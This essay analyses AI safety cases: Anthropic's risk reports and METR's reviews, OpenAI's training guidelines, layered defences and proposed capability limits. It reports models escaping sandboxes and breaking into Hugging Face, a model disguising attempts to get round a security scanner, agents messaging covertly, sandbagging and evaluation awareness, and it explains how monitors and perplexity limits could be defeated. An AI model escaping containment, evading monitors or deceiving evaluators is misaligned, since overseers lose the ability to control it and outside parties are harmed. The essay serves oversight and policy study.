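For a harm that needs only one attempt, the chance of detection would be 10%. It could be close to zero if the model knew which of its actions nobody was watching. Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately, especially a model copying itself to outside computers or running inside the company without authorisation. It expects to detect and stop these before they lead to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz finds this part of the argument unconvincing.

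He also doubts that developers would recognise a single serious attempt if they caught one, because they already see and tolerate a good deal of minor misconduct, and a serious attempt might look much the same. As further evidence, he cites Anthropic's recent record. During some of its cyber evaluations, models had unintended internet access and broke into real systems. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. The review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the company had not fully answered questions about the review, and asked, among other things, whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents.

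Anthropic's list of pathways also has gaps. It concentrates on deliberate harm and leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that most of the damage in the OpenAI incidents, including damage to the training process itself, was a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The report also leaves cyberattacks out of its three main dangers, although cyber incidents were the reason for the higher rating. Anthropic supports its claim that the eight pathways are enough mainly by saying it looked hard for others. The short list of hazards in the lift's safety case had the same weakness.

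Anthropic's ratings are also inconsistent in a simpler way. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", because planting it undetected would be difficult and few people would want to. The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so Anthropic's arguments could never have supported the overall rating of "very low" that it thought they still justified.

A capability jump would weaken the argument, because much of its evidence comes from earlier models. Anthropic says Model 2 is a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which supports relying on that evidence. But it worries that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. Before it uses a new model internally, it now does a short review that relies mostly on tests of earlier versions from the same training. For Model 2, it began with limited use in the parts of the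 company with better controls.

### What METR saw and what it concluded

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments: the pilot, the report on Opus 4.6, and the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. For the pilot, METR read the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, interviewed key employees, and sent questions, such as whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. It found the redactions in the public version justified. But METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and its methods would not have been reliable against a company that set out to mislead it.

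METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Its review also improved Anthropic's argument. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime.

The main disagreement was about reasoning that a model never writes down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple reasoning about a misaligned goal might be almost instinctive, so it would not appear in the chain of thought. They also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic thought a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then trust it with less. METR thought such a model might prefer to mislead researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

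For Opus 4.6, METR again saw the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and it noted that those tests had missed some minor misconduct. The tests could therefore have missed other misconduct too.

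METR added that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, as a service record is for an aircraft. But nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model, and it is weak evidence about a model that would wait for a rare opportunity to cause harm.

METR was most critical of the February argument about automated research. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 could not replace its entry-level researchers, so the risk that the model would dangerously speed up research was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to settle the matter, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey.

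The lowest answer employees could choose was that the model was "unlikely" to be able to replace such a researcher within three months, which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have given this reassuring answer. Five first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it was meant to help rule the ability in or out, and asked them about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

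METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and the model's months in public use, because it concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish the claim.

Timing limited what the review could achieve. METR began on 6 March, finished on 27 April, and published the result on 8 May. By then Anthropic had already written a risk update for the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block a review.

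### The author accepts the risk

In most safety-case regimes, the company also writes the argument. In the British armed forces, the Duty Holder who accepts a risk belongs to the organisation that runs it. But no one outside a frontier developer can overrule its decision. METR could publish its disagreement, but if it had decided that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, the model would have stayed in use unless Anthropic agreed.

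An outside reviewer without that power can still do better than QinetiQ did with the Nimrod, as METR showed when it publicly called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. But a company can choose not to have a review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect directors of Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. It had not requested one for the August report, which Mowshowitz thinks was a mistake. The report does contain a review written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. That review raised the concern that training may have taught the models to do well on the measurements used to judge them.

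Anthropic deserves credit for how much it discloses against its own interest. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first and changed his mind for this reason. In August, for example, Anthropic disclosed a failure in its protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where people rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The February Risk Report came out while the filters were still off, and METR had not reviewed its chapters on chemical and biological weapons. A regulator might also have missed the failure, as the FAA missed the change to MCAS, but the regulator could have chosen which chapters to inspect.

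### Proposals for an outsider who can refuse

Embedding outside evaluators in a company would deal with some of METR's difficulties. The evaluators could see a new model while the company was still training it, check the company's answers against the original records, and observe how staff use the model. A METR staff member has already tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses that the company did not know about. Embedded evaluators would still need a protected right to publish, and embedding alone would not let them block the company's decisions.

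Two heads of AI companies have proposed bodies that could judge such reports. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. The following month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. TechCentral, a South African news site, compared the two plans.

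AI companies would fund the body Hassabis proposed, the US government would give it authority, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably.

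Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, pointed out that comparable international bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. He warned that a voluntary process limited to the companies would solve their problems and let governments appear to be acting. Hassabis did not explain how the body would make Chinese developers take part, and nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

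The American government had already shown that it could refuse without any such body. In June it placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, because Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had no rules. An aviation regulator's refusal is useful partly because the manufacturer knows beforehand what evidence would satisfy the regulator, and the June order gave AI developers no such guidance.

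Neither plan by itself answers the objections to Anthropic's argument. METR took 52 days to review one section of one report, so 30 days may be enough to test for dangerous abilities but not to assess an alignment case. Tests before release would also miss Model 2, which Anthropic does not intend to release. Several of the eight pathways begin inside the company, where a model may have its best opportunities for sabotage. An agency like the FAA would need authority over internal use as well as release, and staff who know enough to challenge the developer.

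European law goes furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its developer, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers apply to models on the European market, but it is less clear how far they apply to models that a company uses only internally. In the United States, audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028. Because developers replace their models within months, an audit will need to examine how a company makes decisions as well as what it decided about a particular model. The value of these audits, and of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, will depend largely on whether a bad result can keep a model out of use.

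### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt objects to how safety cases affect the way people weigh evidence, and he also thinks companies won't manage to write good ones in time. In early 2025 he considered "high-assurance" safety cases, which would show that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe (for example, a total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime). He thought the first companies to build AI that outperforms the best human experts had less than a 20% chance of producing such a case if that AI arrived within four years.

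One reason is that the company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable states. Another is scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. Greenblatt thought that even very favourable evidence might only lower his estimate of the risk of scheming to about 3%, and he put the chance of getting such evidence at about 15%. The company would then need other safeguards to cut the risk twelvefold, to 0.25%. He thought control measures had perhaps a 40% chance of failing to cut it even tenfold without burdening the company more than it could bear.

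Help from earlier AI systems would do little to change this. Greenblatt estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, they could add the equivalent of six years of research, but about five of those years would come from systems that would themselves need a safety case. A company might therefore have a good chance of being safe and still have no way to show it.

Greenblatt did not expect companies to wait until they could make a safety case, because the delay might last many years and cost a company its place as a leading developer. He wouldn't want even the more responsible companies to wait, since they could use their models to reduce the danger from others. If a company will go ahead regardless, requiring safety cases may lead researchers to build tests that the company cites when they show safety but ignores when they show danger. Greenblatt would prefer researchers to look for evidence of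 danger that outsiders can understand, and to estimate the risk without having to reach a favourable conclusion.

The record since then partly supports him. Anthropic has not shown that the risk is below any stated figure, and METR needed other evidence to accept Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. Companies, including Anthropic, have delayed training over safety concerns, but not for the years he thought a proper safety case would take.

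But Anthropic's reports are closer to the risk estimates Greenblatt prefers than to the cases he criticises. They end in a rating that can go up, as it did in August. Haddon-Cave had a similar aim with his "risk cases". A published argument can also supply the evidence of danger that Greenblatt asks for, because outsiders can see where it is weak. Mowshowitz became slightly more worried after reading the August report, because he had expected better arguments and assumed these were the best Anthropic could find.

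Anthropic gave another reply in 2024, when it defended its sketches but predicted that probably none would hold up in detail. It argued that a problem that is hard to solve within one safety case is likely to be hard under other approaches too, so the attempt shows researchers where to work. This justifies writing safety cases even if they fail, but it doesn't justify treating a failed one as permission to continue.

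Greenblatt's doubts that companies would stop also depend on no government forcing them to. He accepts that a pause imposed on every major developer would remove the competitive reason to go ahead, and that tests designed for safety cases would be more useful to someone who expected strong regulation. But he thought governments were unlikely to act quickly enough. The export controls of June 2026 took effect within days, but they were a response to one broken safeguard, and nobody had to judge an argument about alignment before imposing them.

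## OpenAI's safety cases for training after the Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic's risk reports mostly describe models that its staff or customers already use. OpenAI wants developers to make a safety argument earlier, before they let a training run continue. It took this position after several incidents in 2026, each of which disproved an assumption it had made about its models or controls.

### Assumptions that failed

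In the staff trial of its long-running model, OpenAI relied on tests designed for models that work for shorter periods, and on controls that judge one action at a time. When a security scanner blocked the model from getting at other systems' private solutions, the model disguised its next attempt. It also wrote, in its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was getting round the scanner. The monitor that OpenAI added after the trial can catch a model that discloses its evasion in this way, pause its work and alert the user. On 20 July the company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. However, the user, who presumably wants the task finished, decides whether a paused session may continue.

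That same month, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and the company had reduced their safeguards to measure the full danger. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had assumed that containment would hold even with other safeguards reduced. It had also assumed that the agents were isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

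The model that did most of this was a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release. The company's policies had concentrated on models meant for release. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model rated High needed adequate safeguards before deployment, but only one rated Critical also needed them during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applied the company's assessment of severe risks to models deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases.

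OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI's post of 18 August, explains that the company had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI later replayed the July activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that OpenAI would catch a repeat of the same escape, but weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind, because OpenAI already knew what this one looked like.

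After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could safely resume. In August it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold, partly because Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also set a rule that staff should pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

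On 20 September an agent in training nevertheless found a gap in the internet restrictions and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had fixed the delay in noticing an escape, and the monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to look at it three minutes later. But according to 日本時事新聞, it took about two and a half hours to stop the run, roughly five times as long as the August rule seems to allow.

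OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

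OpenAI's tests found before release that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. These results contradicted the assumption that a successor would be at least as well aligned as the model it replaced. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi, OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. A safety case for that training would have to explain why the same faults won't return.

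### The guidelines of 28 September

As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to the use of a model inside or outside the company. The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.

For alignment training, developers should use AI agents and people to find training tasks that reward cheating, and adjust the graders to penalise it. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model penalised for its reasoning may learn to hide it. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set blocking thresholds, results that stop the run from going ahead.

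For containment, developers should strengthen both the sandboxes and the research systems around them. They should use model checkpoints from training to attack these defences, and test every service the model could access. They should keep unalterable records of agents' actions, so that neither a model nor a careless employee can compromise a later investigation.

Monitoring should catch nearly all real misconduct of known kinds (high recall), even if it also raises false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. This rule alone would probably not have shortened the September incident, because someone started reviewing the alert within minutes. By November, OpenAI had gone further by making its systems stop the work automatically when they detect that a model in research has reached the internet.

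The rest of the guidelines concern who decides. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed Chinese account, describes a procedure that runs roughly as follows.

1. The training team prepares the safety case.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
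5. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI wants this responsibility to count in performance reviews. The company should also be able to roll a model back to an earlier version. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to trace what else a misaligned model has been used for, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence. Otherwise, its faults could remain in later models even after developers withdraw it.

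The dissent report is a sensible answer to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, and it resembles the recorded doubts that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It would have been useful on the Nimrod, where nobody seriously challenged the safety case. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, and a dissenter who is right still has to persuade at least one senior leader.

OpenAI also wants the safety case to include a full statement of residual risk. The leaders who review the case could have a role like that of the Duty Holder in the British armed forces, but the guidelines are less clear about how much risk those leaders may accept and on whose behalf.

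### From the sandbox to public release

OpenAI's post of 18 November also describes how the company protects a model at later stages. OpenAI relies on four layers: the model's alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response. The balance among them changes as the model gains access to more people and systems.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
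|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes with no live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | OpenAI's ordinary systems, including its source code and Slack | Alignment, automated classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' own tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm in research, so it restricts what the model can reach. 日本時事新聞 lists three further reasons for strict controls at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI had 10,000 agents work on a single mathematical problem. And training involves a vast number of actions that no one reviews individually.

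OpenAI has built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in their program. This is an improvement, but in September almost all of the delay came before anyone gave the instruction.

When employees start using a model for ordinary work, OpenAI has to give up much of the containment. The model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and the software that runs its other safeguards. Before this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitorability, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. It adds the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have, and by default requires employees using Codex, its programming tool, to run an automatic check on risky actions.

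When a model first leaves the sandbox, the safety argument moves from control towards trustworthiness, in Clymer and colleagues' terms. The alignment tests therefore matter most at that point, which may be weeks or months before the public sees the model. If the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, OpenAI would be giving it access to the company's own systems based on misleading evidence.

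At release, the number of users and tasks grows sharply, and some users will try to cause harm. OpenAI runs more tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. After release, it can compare suspicious activity across many accounts, which isn't possible when checking a single conversation.

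### Whether one model can weaken every layer

OpenAI's reason for having several layers is that if one fails, the others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four fails to stop a dangerous action one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is

0.1<sup>4</sup> = 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a more capable model raises each layer's failure rate to three in ten. The chance that all four fail becomes

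0.3<sup>4</sup> = 81 in 10,000

Each layer still stops most dangerous actions, but the overall risk is 81 times as high. A jump in capability could have this effect because the same general improvement bears on every layer:

- Alignment: a model that is better at recognising tests can pass more of them without being aligned.
- Containment: a model that is better at finding software flaws is more likely to find a way out.
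- Blocking safeguards: a model can learn what a safeguard fails to notice, as the long-running model did with the scanner.
- Monitoring: a model that can do more without writing down its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read.

Under the FAA's rule for aircraft, the loss of all four layers would count as a single failure unless OpenAI could show that the layers were independent.

The layers also share components. Models review other models' reasoning and tool use, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models test the sandboxes by trying to escape. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it expects models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. It sees this as an advantage because the defences would improve along with the models they guard against.

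That is a reasonable hope if the defending models are reliable. But the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together even though different people wrote them, and models from the same company may share much of their training, so they could easily share blind spots. A misaligned model could also hold back when asked to attack a sandbox, so that staff would trust a weak sandbox.

Other controls depend much less on any model's judgement or good behaviour. OpenAI cuts the whole research cluster off from the internet, and has tried to design its network so that one compromised part can't restore access by itself. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop producing output. The first stage of monitoring looks at activity inside the network, so it doesn't depend entirely on what the model writes. These controls are closer to the software-free backup at Sizewell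 B, and they deserve more confidence than a second model checking the first. However, the strongest of them, cutting off internet access, is available only in research.

Monitoring everything is also expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that it added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

The incidents provide a little evidence about whether the layers fail independently. In July, containment failed while monitoring had gaps and OpenAI had deliberately reduced other safeguards. With two of the four layers missing, the chance of failure in the illustration rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, without any change in the model. In September, containment failed but monitoring caught the escape. This shows that the two don't always fail together, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often they would.

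### York's criticism and the BIG argument

Feakins and colleagues at York argue that AI safety cases have mostly been used to argue that a finished model is safe to deploy, and the July break-in fits that criticism. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on decisions about a "deployment window" and say only that their framework could be adapted to cover training. Safety engineers expect a safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired.

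The early decisions about a frontier model include which dangerous material to remove from the pretraining data and whether to build a type of model whose reasoning people will struggle to follow. Once the model exists, testers can measure the results of these decisions but can't easily reverse them.

The criticism is slightly too broad. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues defined a safety case as an explanation of why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and they counted design and training as development. But their worked example was a case for releasing a model, and OpenAI's policies before July similarly emphasized release.

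The York researchers' alternative is the BIG argument, which Habli, Hawkins and their colleagues set out in 2025. The letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded:

- Balanced: the case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and is open about conflicts between them.
- Integrated: it connects those concerns to a technical argument about the whole system, and connects that in turn to an argument about the AI model inside it.
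- Grounded: it follows established safety practice, such as defining the context of use and putting the most effort into the greatest risks.

For a training run, this approach would treat the model as one part of a system that also includes the graders, shared services, monitoring and the staff who respond to alerts. That would have suited the July evaluation, where the danger came from combining capable agents with reduced safeguards and weak isolation. A reviewer of the whole system would have had reason to ask what protection would remain if the sandbox failed.

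A safety case also suits a training run better than a public chatbot. OpenAI chooses the run's tasks, tools and network connections, so it can state the operating domain fairly precisely.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of the York criticism. They require a safety argument while developers can still change the training tasks, adjust the graders or abandon the run, and they use past incidents as evidence. But the case begins only with reinforcement learning, after the company has chosen the architecture and finished pretraining. If the design of Astra's successor made it even harder to monitor, a case written at this stage would come too late to prevent that.

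Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the argument by stage. They criticise other researchers' proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. In their own illustration, a single argument covers each hazard's controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. OpenAI requires a safety review between stages and carries some evidence forward, but it has not shown that one continuous argument connects the stages. The closest it comes to covering retirement is the duty to trace a misaligned model's data and grading.

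### Critics, assessors and unpublished cases

Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that OpenAI's plan, if carried out in full, would be "miles ahead of where we are today". But he doubts that even the full list would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries that the plan relies on enumerating risks. A team can write down every residual risk it has thought of, get three senior approvals, and still miss the most important risk.

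He also wants OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something seriously wrong, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for tactical reasons. This would give the company far more to learn from than completed break-ins do. He would extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that it doesn't rest with one level of management.

Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI starts by assuming reinforcement learning must go on and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks it should instead guarantee that training won't interfere with anyone else's systems, and forgo the training if it can't. His objection shows a gap in how residual risk is treated, because OpenAI's leaders accept the risk of a training run, but much of the harm in July fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the decision. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's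 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's allegation that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is intended to complement its safety cases. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI uses after training, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train. Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

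- Training did not give the model incentives to subvert its overseers.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Together, these claims would make a respectable outline for a safety case about alignment. The fourth supports the second and third, because tests and records reveal little about subversion that leaves no trace. Astra's less revealing chain of thought has weakened the fourth claim most.

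Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI has not said that any of the four assessors can stop a training run.

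OpenAI has published its guidelines, a technical report on the July break-in, and descriptions of its monitoring and its controls at each stage. It also discloses some incidents of misalignment under a policy that lets any employee nominate one for publication. It does not appear to have published a completed safety case for any training run, a dissent report, or the values of its blocking thresholds. Unless OpenAI has shown them the safety case for a training run, outsiders cannot yet go through it and say which steps they find unconvincing, as Mowshowitz could with Anthropic's August report.

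## Limits on capability, slower steps and mathematical guarantees

OpenAI's vetoes and layers of protection must work for whatever model training produces. In November 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed ways to make this easier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on capability limits that their models may not exceed until monitoring improves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow the steps from one model to the next. An older research programme, guaranteed safe AI, would replace much of the testing with mathematical proof.

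### How a shared limit would work

In an essay for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to pass an agreed limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The standard would be a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought. Developers would then set a new limit and milestone.

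PYMNTS points out that he did not specify a first limit or a date. But his forecast of major new abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.7 (lower is better) suggests where a limit might be set. If developers settled on 0.70, the procedure might run as follows.

1. Developers agree on a test text that none of them trains on, and on how to score it.
2. Each developer measures its model at regular points during pretraining.
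3. A run that reaches 0.70 stops.
4. Developers and outside experts test whether monitoring has reached the milestone, using the models that already exist.
5. If it has, every developer may continue to the next limit, say 0.68. If not, they all wait.

An advantage of this procedure is that nobody has to know which abilities lie beyond 0.70. Developers can also take the measurement before giving the model tools or letting employees use it.

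A limit on computing power would be simpler to check but would become less effective as methods improve. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to reach a given score, a developer under a fixed cap can train a model that would previously have needed twice the cap. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz in thezvi, speaking personally, thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power alone, but isn't sure it is the right one.

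Pachocki is particularly worried about algorithms because AI may soon be inventing them. Better models produce better ideas for improving pretraining, which lead to still better models. He thinks AI could produce a rush of such ideas as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics, and that research on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. He attributes most of OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

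### The milestone and OpenAI's two principles

On 30 November OpenAI put the proposal in more general terms. One of its two principles is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI thinks the test for the earliest threshold should be monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown.

OpenAI hasn't said how well a monitor would have to perform. Suppose the milestone required it to catch at least 99% of serious misconduct. By the same arithmetic as for aircraft, the monitor would have to catch all of about 300 planted cases for testers to be 95% confident that it met the standard. They would also have to show that the planted cases resemble what a misaligned model would do.

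The monitor would have passed its tests on models at 0.70, but the permission would cover models beyond 0.70, and evidence from one model may not hold for the next. Astra's chain of thought revealed much less about misconduct than its predecessor's, so a monitor that worked well on the predecessor could have failed on Astra. Developers could reduce this risk by repeating the monitoring tests at several points between 0.70 and 0.68 and stopping if the monitor began to miss cases.

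The other principle would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A developer therefore couldn't satisfy this principle by proving that its model was aligned. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but neither OpenAI nor Pachocki gives a score for people, so perplexity can't yet show how far ahead of people a model is.

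Some politicians want a limit that no milestone would lift. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. They would still have to define superintelligence, and enforcers would need a way to measure how close a model was to it.

### Ways around a perplexity limit

Companies normally want good scores, but under a limit they would have a reason to want bad ones. The simplest trick would be to change the tokeniser. Suppose two equally good models each need 0.3 bits of information to predict one byte of the test text. One splits the text into pieces of four bytes on average, the other into pieces of three. Their log-perplexities per piece are

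0.3 × 4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.83 and 0.3 × 3 × ln 2 ≈ 0.62

Under a limit of 0.70, the first company could continue training and the second would have to stop. Scoring per byte, as Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests, would prevent this. But a company could also deliberately make its model do worse on the test by leaving out training data that resembles the test text. If the test were OpenAI's own code, a model trained on little code would look less capable than it was.

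A larger and entirely legitimate way around the limit is to improve models through training after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score of about 0.91, OpenAI could still have built most of its models up to GPT-5.2, including its first reasoning models, because nearly all its progress in that period came from this later training. Developers who reached the limit would probably move people and computing into reinforcement learning, where perplexity measures very little.

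Some evidence also supports the proposal. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A perplexity limit might therefore have slowed the company at about the right moment, though the timing could be a coincidence.

Pachocki and OpenAI want to combine perplexity with other measures, which would cover some of what it misses. For instance, developers could agree to stop when a model completes a simulated attack in a set percentage of attempts. But weak elicitation and sandbagging would undermine those measures, just as they undermined the inability argument for cyberattacks.

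### Who would check, and who would enforce

A company's rivals would have to trust its reported score unless somebody else could see the calculation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called embedded outside evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators with access to the training records could calculate the score themselves and ask what had changed since the last model. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz observes that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

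Not all developers have agreed even to publish their scores. Microsoft followed OpenAI in doing so, but Anthropic had not by late November. Mowshowitz says Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities but has not named one to use instead. He also thinks American securities law may have made it hard for the company to publish anything before 14 December, because it had just sold shares to the public.

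Neither Pachocki nor OpenAI proposes a penalty for a company that passes the limit, and OpenAI stresses that cautious companies shouldn't lose ground to less cautious ones. Without enforcement, companies that stopped at the limit would lose ground to any company that ignored it. Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

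### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic has slowed some of its own work without waiting for an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. But he thinks developers should now slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

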